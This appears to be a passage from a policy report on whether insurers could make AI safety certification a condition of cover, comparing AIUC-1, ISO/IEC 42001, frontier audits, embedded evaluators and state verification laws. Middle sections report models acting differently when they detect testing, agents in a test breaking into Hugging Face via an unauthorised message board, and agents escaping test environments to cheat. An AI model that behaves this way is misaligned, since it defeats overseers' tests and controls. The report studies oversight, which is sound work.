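| Validity | 12 months, with tests at least every three | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Until a key assumption no longer holds |
| Early end | A missed test | A serious breach that the company does not correct | A major change or incident, which prompts a review |

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 has six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 controls in the January 2026 version. A control is something the company must do or build. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the count may have changed since.

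According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the security controls for the refund agent would include filtering what customers type, preventing the agent from acting beyond its authority, and restricting who can administer it. For safety, the company would have to list the harmful, irrelevant or invented outputs the agent might produce and test for them before release. It would also need people to review high-risk outputs and outsiders to carry out three types of testing. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, welcomes the outside testing but calls safety an "incredibly opaque and subjective" area for controls.

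The process starts with an agreement on which agents the assessment covers. A company with ten agents might certify only the safest one, so an underwriter should check that the certificate names the agent she is insuring. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit against the standard, auditors then review the company's production code, settings and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, puts the whole process at roughly 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months if the agent is tested every quarter.

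Schellman, an audit firm, collects evidence and writes detailed reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of a client's policies and operational controls. All three firms sell the services they describe. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, so no outside body vouches for them.

The quarterly tests are probably the most useful part for an insurer, because they produce recent evidence about the insured product. But if the refund company passes its test on 1 March and switches to a new model on 10 March, the agent could run for almost 12 weeks before anyone outside the company tests it again. An underwriter could prevent this delay by requiring a new test whenever the model changes.

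### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI: who is responsible, how it assesses risks, what records it keeps and how it corrects mistakes. A certifier could therefore approve the refund company without testing how its agent handles refund requests.

This certificate has some advantages over AIUC-1. Outside bodies accredit the certifiers, and it assesses management habits, which change more slowly than software. A company that investigates complaints properly should notice a failing agent sooner. But an underwriter cannot calculate an error rate from a well-run complaints process, and a company could replace its model many times before a three-year certificate expires.

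Companies may want both certificates, and BSI audits for both. An underwriter might reasonably accept ISO/IEC 42001 as proof that someone is in charge and AIUC-1 as proof that the product works.

### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Neither certificate is good evidence about catastrophic misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon, or about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot easily stop it.

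AIUC-1 includes an area on harm to society, but an assessor who tests the refund agent tests the underlying model only behind that product's filters and narrow permissions. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would look for the same model in a less restricted product, or steal a copy. The refund company could pass every test without knowing how well the developer protects the model from theft.

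Loss of control could also begin at the developer, before any customer has the model. The refund company has no control over that stage, so auditing the company's code and logs would not help.

These gaps matter less if the policy limits its cover to match them. Trout and colleagues treat weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control as risks that need purpose-built institutions. They also advise insurers to exclude some losses for now, including those caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. An underwriter who followed this advice would cover the refund company mainly for its own product's mistakes, which are roughly what AIUC-1 tests for. A similar certificate would not be enough to insure the frontier developer.

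### Auditing the whole developer

Brundage and colleagues designed their audits for frontier developers. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would look at a developer's computing hardware, decision-making and models, including those it uses only internally. Brundage works for AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

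The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper describes this level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, accept fewer claims without checking them, and assess risks across the company. The paper sets this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

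Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only a level 4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditors about something important. An insurer that relies on an audit today must therefore accept some risk of deception, as ship insurers did when owners hid defects from surveyors.

An assurance level measures how confident the auditors are in their findings, not how safe they found the model to be. A developer whose level 2 audit uncovered serious faults could still meet a policy condition that required only "level 2 or above". To make safety a condition of cover, the underwriter would also have to require satisfactory results.

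Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor for rapid changes. An insurer could tie cover to the same triggers, though a developer would want assurance that an automatic alarm could not cancel its policy by mistake.

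### Why a model can pass and still be dangerous

Frontier models change quickly, and outside testers have struggled to keep up. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the much more capable Mythos two months later. Some testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now got days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several testers may also have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

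Good tests are getting more expensive too. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

More time and money would not solve the problem of rare failures. After n independent tests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate p, at 95 percent confidence, is the solution to

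(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n.

To show that a disaster happens less than once in ten million tasks, an assessor would need about 30 million realistic tests without a failure. That might be possible for automated refunds, but not for tasks that take an agent several days or need an expert to judge the result.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a different weakness. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish the least a model is capable of, but not the most. If a model breaks into a secure computer network, it has that ability. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, and a criminal with better tools might succeed. They consider this a limit of the current approach to testing that more careful testers could not overcome.

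Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced pollution until it was over. An AI model can learn to do something similar in training, without anyone programming it to. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported signs of test awareness in 1 to 2 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for some later experimental models. Those figures come from different models, so they are weak evidence of a steady trend.

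Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, also described experiments that directly changed the model's awareness of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. This is a serious problem for certification because the formula above assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it does not, more tests of the same kind will not correct the error.

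Assessors can partly get around this by reading the model's written reasoning, studying its internal workings or checking records of how it behaves in everyday use. They need the developer's permission for most of this.

### A break-in during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, over several days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, later sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack.

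A certificate for a finished product would not have covered this, because the agents were part of a test before release. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An earlier approval of the same models with their safeguards on would have described a different system.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants developers to let evaluators like itself work inside their companies, but the timing of the incident supports the conclusion.

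A company-wide audit would at least have had the right scope. Auditors could have checked whether the test environment was properly isolated, whether anyone monitored the agents' messages to one another, and who had the authority to stop the test. It is unclear whether they would have found the weakness in time. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier might have reviewed OpenAI's testing procedures, but probably would not have tried to break them.

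The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. A certificate could require both, and it could be suspended after a serious incident until the investigation ended. The insurer would then learn about near misses as well as claims.

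### What developers let assessors see

METR had already tried assessing companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access similar to an employee's.

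Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had started work in its offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

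METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say when an important finding depended on missing evidence, which a simple pass would not reveal, but an underwriter reading the public version would still have to trust METR's judgement.

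She could ask to see the full report in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing unredacted audits with company boards, executives and some regulators, but do not mention insurers. A developer that wanted a large amount of cover would have good reason to share them with its lead underwriter too.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four assessors.

| Assessor | Main question | Notable terms |
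|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward? | Sets its own priorities within that run |
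| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks, starting in early December |

All four can publish something, but with restrictions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI may ask for redactions and that Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Those are the models an insurer would most want to know about after July. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

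Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

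Critics said this fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

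Publication can also come late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. The delay is sensible when publication would help attackers. But if the developer's insurance came up for renewal during the delay, the underwriter might rely on an old report while the developer already knew of a serious fault. English law requires a business buying insurance to disclose the important facts it knows, and a policy could state that these include assessors' unpublished findings.

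An underwriter should ask for the reasoning behind a certificate as well as the verdict. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A certificate marked only "pass" would have hidden these weaknesses, which an insurer would want to know about before accepting Anthropic's next argument.

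### What an underwriter could rely on

A certificate for an ordinary product could be fairly precise. It might record that an assessor gave version 4.1 of the refund agent 30,000 realistic requests in February, that the agent made no unauthorised payment above $1,000, and that the certificate ends if the company changes the model or lets the agent handle other kinds of payment. By the formula above, the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. If the test resembled real use and the agent handles 200,000 requests a year, the underwriter can plan for no more than about 20 unauthorised payments of that size a year.

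A certificate would have to test specific claims made by the frontier developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove what developers say about their own safety. An assessor could confirm, for example, that the company monitors all its internal agents, that named staff can shut them down, and that the records of a particular training run contain no sign of a model trying to disable its monitors. The insurer could require the developer to promise that the records it handed over were complete. If the developer had hidden some, the insurer might be able to refuse to pay out.

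Evidence of who can stop a dangerous test would be useful to an underwriter, because a company that cannot provide it is a bad risk at almost any price. But the assessor could not promise that the model lacks abilities the tests failed to elicit, or that it behaves as well when it detects no monitoring. The assessor also could not vouch for the version the developer releases three months later. No existing test can show that the annual chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 rather than one in 100. For a policy with a $1 billion limit, the expected annual loss is $100,000 at the lower probability and $10 million at the higher.

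## Would the largest developers accept the condition without a law?

Refusing to insure a company puts pressure on it only if it needs the insurance. Tunnel builders followed the insurers' code because they could not borrow money without cover. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have more ways to operate without insurance.

### What the developers have bought

According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. There seems to be no comparable public figure for the other three companies.

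That sum would cover a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle its copyright case. A federal judge in San Francisco approved the settlement in July (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*). CSIS describes Anthropic as paying from its own funds, but *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports only that insurance did not fully cover the settlement, so insurers may have contributed.

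Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company issues before first selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. It warned investors that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so the warning is not a forecast. But Anthropic evidently expects to keep operating and sell its shares despite a large gap in its insurance.

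The gap may be due more to insurers than to the developers. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models. If so, OpenAI might have bought more cover if anyone had offered it, and an insurer willing to provide a few billion dollars of cover could ask for a lot in return.

### Who might insist on insurance

Business customers often ask for proof of insurance before they sign a contract. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling to large companies. But a customer that asks only for proof of general liability cover might accept a policy that excludes generative AI. Customers also have few suppliers. CSIS reports that large businesses accept liability terms from model providers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because the alternative is to do without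 frontier AI. A business in that position is unlikely to insist on a safety certificate. Such customers have even less leverage over Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising.

Lenders care mainly about the property that secures their loans. A bank that finances a data centre will want it insured against fire, but has less reason to ask about harm done by the models it runs, unless a lawsuit could bankrupt the borrower. That is conceivable for OpenAI or Anthropic but very unlikely for Google or Meta.

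Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they don't need each one to be fully insured. They may even cover losses themselves in place of an insurer. CSIS cites reports that Anthropic has considered using investors' money to pay future settlements.

Directors have a more personal reason to want insurance. If shareholders sue them after a disaster, directors' and officers' insurance pays for their lawyers and often for the damages. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover. An underwriter could require a company-wide safety audit as a condition of cover, which is probably the most promising way to reach all four companies without a law. However, these policies cover claims that directors failed in their duties, not every injury a model causes, and insurers of directors have a poor record of restraining misconduct.

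No American law appears to require frontier developers to insure against the harm their models do.

### Whether they could pay for a disaster themselves

Trout asked whether each developer could survive a $20 billion liability, which he treats as the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he found that Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have had to raise the money from investors, who might have refused after a disaster.

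Anthropic has grown a great deal since Trout put its revenue at about $2 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) links to a report that gives revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. A net loss can include accounting charges that use no cash, so the figure does not show that Anthropic was running out of money. Its ability to pay for a disaster still seems to depend heavily on investors' confidence.

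| Developer | Known cover for AI risks | Use of a captive | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $300 million, reported in 2025 | Reportedly explored | Perhaps, with investors' help |
| Anthropic | Amount not public | Reportedly explored | Perhaps, with investors' help |
| Google | Amount not public | Yes, for some cyber and platform risks | Yes |
| Meta | Amount not public | Yes, for some cyber and platform risks | Yes |

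Contracts also reduce the liability that developers need to insure. OpenAI limits its liability to each business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports comparable terms at Anthropic and other providers. Suppose 1,000 businesses each pay OpenAI $100,000 a year, and a faulty model costs each of them $3 million. Together they lose $3 billion, but OpenAI owes them at most $100 million.

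The caps have exceptions, including some intellectual property claims. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit. A cap also binds only the customer who agreed to it. A bystander harmed by a model can sue the developer for the full amount, and so can an author whose books the developer copied. Claims by these outsiders may be the developers' largest uninsured risk, and outsiders have no contract in which to demand insurance.

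### Captives

A captive is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. If Google paid its captive $50 million a year to cover AI claims and the captive later paid out $400 million, Google's shareholders would bear the loss. Using a captive lets the parent set money aside and avoid paying an outside insurer's profit margin. Trout adds that it also lets the parent share less information and deal directly with reinsurers.

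A certification condition would have little effect on a captive insurer, because to enforce it the managers would have to refuse cover to their own employer. The condition could still apply if the captive bought reinsurance, since a Lloyd's syndicate taking on part of Google's AI risk could demand a certificate as any other insurer could. But the largest companies can raise money elsewhere. Trout cites Alphabet's use of catastrophe bonds for earthquake cover. Investors buy these bonds for the interest and lose some or all of their money if the catastrophe happens.

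### The case that developers are poor customers

Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring whether to start an AI insurance company, decided not to sell to frontier developers. They reasoned that developers are mostly too large to need outside insurance and know far more about the risk than an insurer does.

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that covering a frontier developer against catastrophes might cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. A developer that put the annual chance of a full claim at 1 percent would expect to get back an average of $3 million a year, so it might reasonably decide not to buy. If a developer were eager to buy at that price, the insurer would have to consider whether the developer knew its risk was higher.

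A certificate could narrow the gap between these estimates. But a developer that doesn't need the policy can refuse to let the assessors in, and is more likely to if it worries that they will leak its secrets or write a report that helps people sue it.

OpenAI has bought cover and Anthropic has policies too, and both companies have allowed outside assessments without an insurer requiring them. They might well accept a certificate based on work those assessors already do, but they would probably resist one that let an underwriter delay a profitable release. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position.

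### Pressure from the developers' customers

Insurers may have more influence over the businesses that use the models than over their developers. Developers cap their liability, so a hospital or software company must bear most of its own losses, and it is less likely than Google to be able to afford them.

Flo and Rudolf interviewed 20 potential customers. Several companies that sold AI for legal work would have bought a policy immediately, and one had designed its own with a specialist insurer. At least one needed the policy mainly to satisfy a contract. Many interviewees worried most about their reputation, which no payout would repair, but Flo and Rudolf thought that being insured might itself reassure buyers. Other companies saw no need for cover because a person checked the AI's work. The sample was small, and the interviews date from the time of GPT-4. Demand may be higher now that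 agents do more work unsupervised.

An insurer could cover only products built on a certified model. The companies selling those products would then demand certification from the model developers, much as building owners did from makers of electrical goods. The insurer would first need a suitable certificate to require, and AIUC-1 does not cover the companies that supply the models.

For the condition to work, at least one leading developer would also have to get certified. Three companies supply the models behind most deployments, so if all three refused, the insurer would have to turn away most of its customers or drop the condition. Once one accepted, the other two would risk losing sales, so the developer with the least to fear from an assessment would have a reason to go first.

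A discount would probably not be enough to start this process. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on a model and $200,000 on AI insurance. A 25 percent discount for using a certified model would save it $50,000, or 1 percent of what it spends on the model. It would not switch to a worse model for that. It might switch if every insurer refused to cover it without a certified model, but Testudo and others already sell cover without requiring one.

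Without a law, Google and Meta could probably ignore the condition, while OpenAI and Anthropic might accept a mild version in return for much more cover than they can buy today. Developers may find a legal requirement easier to accept, because it would bind their rivals too. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. The request suggests that at least one developer would rather have a common rule than act alone, although mandatory checks are not the same as compulsory insurance.

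### Why some companies buy too little insurance

The traditional argument for compulsory insurance concerns judgment-proof companies, which cannot pay for all the harm they might do. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. Ignoring the insurer's expenses, full cover would cost $200 million a year. But the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so going uninsured costs it an average of $20 million a year. Most of the benefit of the insurance would go to the victims, so the developer has little reason to buy it.

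Trout cites strong evidence of this behaviour from studies of environmental damage. These include research on drilling companies, which suggests that compulsory insurance can help. In theory, a company close to bankruptcy might instead spend too much on safety, because the people suing it would otherwise get the money. Trout notes that this effect matters less for rare disasters.

Trout once described judgment-proofness, the inability of developers to pay for all the harm they might cause, as the main distortion in the frontier AI industry. He was surprised to conclude that insurers could do more good by correcting other distortions, such as the race for market share. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies, OpenAI and xAI, had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, a law that only guaranteed money for victims would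 do little for safety, and an outside insurer would have to change how developers behave.

### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio wants AI developers to be required to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators are, because he thinks insurers' scrutiny would push developers to spend more on safety. CSIS takes the proposal seriously but points out that the American nuclear law covers a small, easily identified group of roughly a hundred reactors, with few operators and one federal regulator.

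The effect of compulsory insurance would depend on the details. Trout contrasts a badly designed law with a better one.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small product accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | Around $100 million | Around $2 billion or more |
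| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for risks such as infrastructure failure or weapons of mass destruction |
| Pure captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's finances | No minimum rating | A high rating for financial strength |

Trout expects several insurers to compete under the broad law by charging low prices. They would collect claims data, put little effort into preventing accidents, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would meet the requirement through pure captives, which insure only their owner, so no outsider would examine the developers.

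Under the narrow law, a single claim could cost an insurer $2 billion, so it would have to study the danger in advance. It would also have only a few companies to inspect. Neither design includes a safety certificate, but the insurer could demand one or, as Weil would prefer, itself take responsibility for judging the developer's safety.

Barring captives matters most for Google and Meta. They can already pay for large losses, so another $2 billion of cover would do little more to protect their victims. The law would affect them mainly by making them satisfy someone outside the company. It would do less about smaller developers, which are the most likely to be judgment-proof, because a law limited to frontier AI might not cover them.

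### Cost

If Trout's estimate of 6 to 10 percent of the limit still held at $2 billion, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year. That is expensive for insurance, since technology companies typically pay 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit to insure against professional mistakes. But even $200 million is only a little over 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026.

A small developer could not afford that premium. In mid-2025 the French company Mistral had revenue of roughly $30 million a year, by Trout's figures, so the premium would have been at least four times that. He suggests that if the law covered smaller developers, the required limit could rise with the scale of their activity. That would make the law affordable, but a small company with a very capable model could still cause a large disaster.

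### Capacity

The more serious problem is that there may be no insurer willing to sell the policy. Trout expects a few specialist insurers to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, but thinks the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. A law requiring $2 billion would then amount to a ban on frontier development, which he does not want.

Insurers have the money to write large policies. Some airlines and nuclear operators have policies in the low billions of dollars, and American property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus. But that surplus also backs their policies on homes, cars and factories, and insurers prefer not to risk it on something they cannot price.

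Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual like the nuclear industry's. If developers failed to agree on one, governments would make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool in which each insurer takes a share of the risk. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual, which would give developers a reason to agree.

A mutual with so few members could not spread its risks widely. If four developers each paid $150 million a year, one $2 billion claim would use up more than three years of premiums, so the mutual would need a lot of capital or reinsurance from the start. Its main advantage would be that each member would lose money when another was careless. Flo and Rudolf had a similar idea, in which developers would jointly back insurance for AI products. They also listed good reasons for developers to refuse: developers could spend the capital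 on staff and computing power instead, the pool would make the public trust their rivals more, and they would have to comply with insurance regulations.

Even a successful mutual might cover only the first few billion dollars of a disaster. Governments would have to decide whether to pay for the rest.

### Moving elsewhere

An AI developer could avoid a law requiring insurance by training its next model in a country without such a law, whereas a power company cannot move a reactor abroad. The law would be harder to avoid if it applied to every company selling AI in a market, wherever the company was based.

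Shipping shows that placing conditions on insurance can work. CSIS explains that tankers must carry liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. Shipowners therefore need it wherever they register their vessels. In 2012, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

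Few developers would give up American or European customers to avoid a premium of 1 percent of their revenue. A rule about sales would work less well for models that anyone can download, because a developer abroad could publish one without selling anything. It could also miss accidents that happen before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the law would have to require insurance from the start of training or testing. A country could enforce that requirement only against developers with staff, computers or sales within its reach.

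## Who should choose and pay the certifier?

A certifier that depends on one customer for its income has a reason to please that customer. Shipowners choose and pay the societies that inspect their ships, and some have used this power to get lenient inspections. A frontier developer could hire its certifier in the same way, choose one from a list of government-licensed bodies, or leave the choice to its insurer.

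Suppose a certifier charges $3 million a year and finds a serious fault in a developer's newest model. If the developer hired the certifier, both gain from a lenient report, because the developer can release the model on time and the certifier keeps its contract. An accident might later damage the certifier's reputation, but the insurer and the victims would bear most of the losses, and they had no say in choosing the certifier.

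If certifiers need a government licence, one that passes a faulty model risks losing it. Suppose the licence is worth $20 million in future profits, and there is a 2 percent chance that the fault will cause an accident that leads the government to revoke it. The expected penalty for leniency is $400,000, far less than the $3 million fee the certifier might lose by failing the model. But if government inspectors rechecked its work and had a one in four chance of catching the lenient report, the expected penalty would be about $5 million. Licensing therefore depends heavily on officials who check certificates before an accident happens.

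Suppose an insurer hires the certifier and covers the developer for up to $500 million. A 2 percent chance of paying the full amount costs the insurer an average of $10 million a year, so it wants to know about the fault. But it does not need the developer to fix the fault, because it could insure the faulty model for a premium of $30 million and still expect a profit. The developer's reason to fix the fault would be a lower premium.

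### The IVO model

Advocates of licensing want governments to set safety outcomes and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers achieve them. Each IVO would write its own technical requirements and compete for developers' business.

Weil describes two versions of the idea. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

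They argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. An IVO could change its tests as soon as a new kind of attack appeared. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, for example, an IVO could introduce new methods on the day it notified the state attorney general, who would then have six months to reject them.

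CSIS also recommends licensed IVOs, mainly because they could tell insurers which safeguards a customer really has. Fathom sponsored the CSIS research, so the recommendation is not independent support for Fathom's policy.

### The laws and bills

Connecticut and California have passed IVO laws. Ohio and the US Congress have bills pending.

| | Connecticut | California | Ohio | FRONTIER Act (federal) |
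|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Bill in a House committee | Bill in the House of Representatives |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | No | Yes, if they are very large |
| Who approves IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection | Government Operations Agency | Attorney general | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
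| Can an IVO lose its approval after a model it verified fails? | Yes, if the harm reveals a serious weakness in its methods | The agency must write the rules by 2028 | Yes, unless the attorney general lets it correct the problem | Yes, unless it had warned of the fault and the developer ignored its advice |

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot program. Each applicant must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, a way to measure it and a target. It must also explain how it will avoid conflicts of interest, but the act does not specify who pays the IVOs. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins, which is probably too soon to learn whether verified models cause fewer accidents.

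LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that California's Senate Bill 813 stalled in May 2025 and resumed in January 2026. Weil wrote in July 2026 that it had failed, but it was then still before an Assembly committee. The Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the governor signed it on 9 September. The same day, he signed a companion bill that creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the California framework the first in the nation, although Connecticut passed its pilot a few months earlier.

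The final text of *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) lets IVOs accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a passing grade, but it does not stop a developer unhappy with its result from hiring a different IVO the next year.

Ohio's bill had two committee hearings in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. Hadfield and a representative of Fathom were among the witnesses. There is no sign that the committee has voted, and the bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends this year.

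The federal bill would apply to the companies most relevant to frontier AI insurance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a very large developer as one that had more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. A risk can count as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

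Six members of the House from both parties sponsor the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since 23 July, when the House referred the bill to two committees. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, according to BillTrack50. The Connecticut and California schemes might survive because they are voluntary.

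### What a certificate does in court

Suppose a certified AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and the injured patient sues the developer. The certificate could be evidence for the court to weigh, create a presumption in the developer's favour, or block the claim.

In California, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A jury might treat the audit as a sign of care and still find for the patient if the developer had ignored earlier complaints. Connecticut allows such evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for the harms the certificate covers. A developer that acted recklessly or misled its IVO loses the benefit. Developers cannot use the certificate as a defence when the state takes them to court.

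Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer is not liable until the patient proves otherwise. Ohio's version would be very hard to overcome because the patient would need "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than most civil cases require, that the developer committed one of several listed wrongs and that this caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, hiding a known risk from the IVO and failing to make a correction the IVO ordered. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a developer that was careless but honest with its IVO would usually win.

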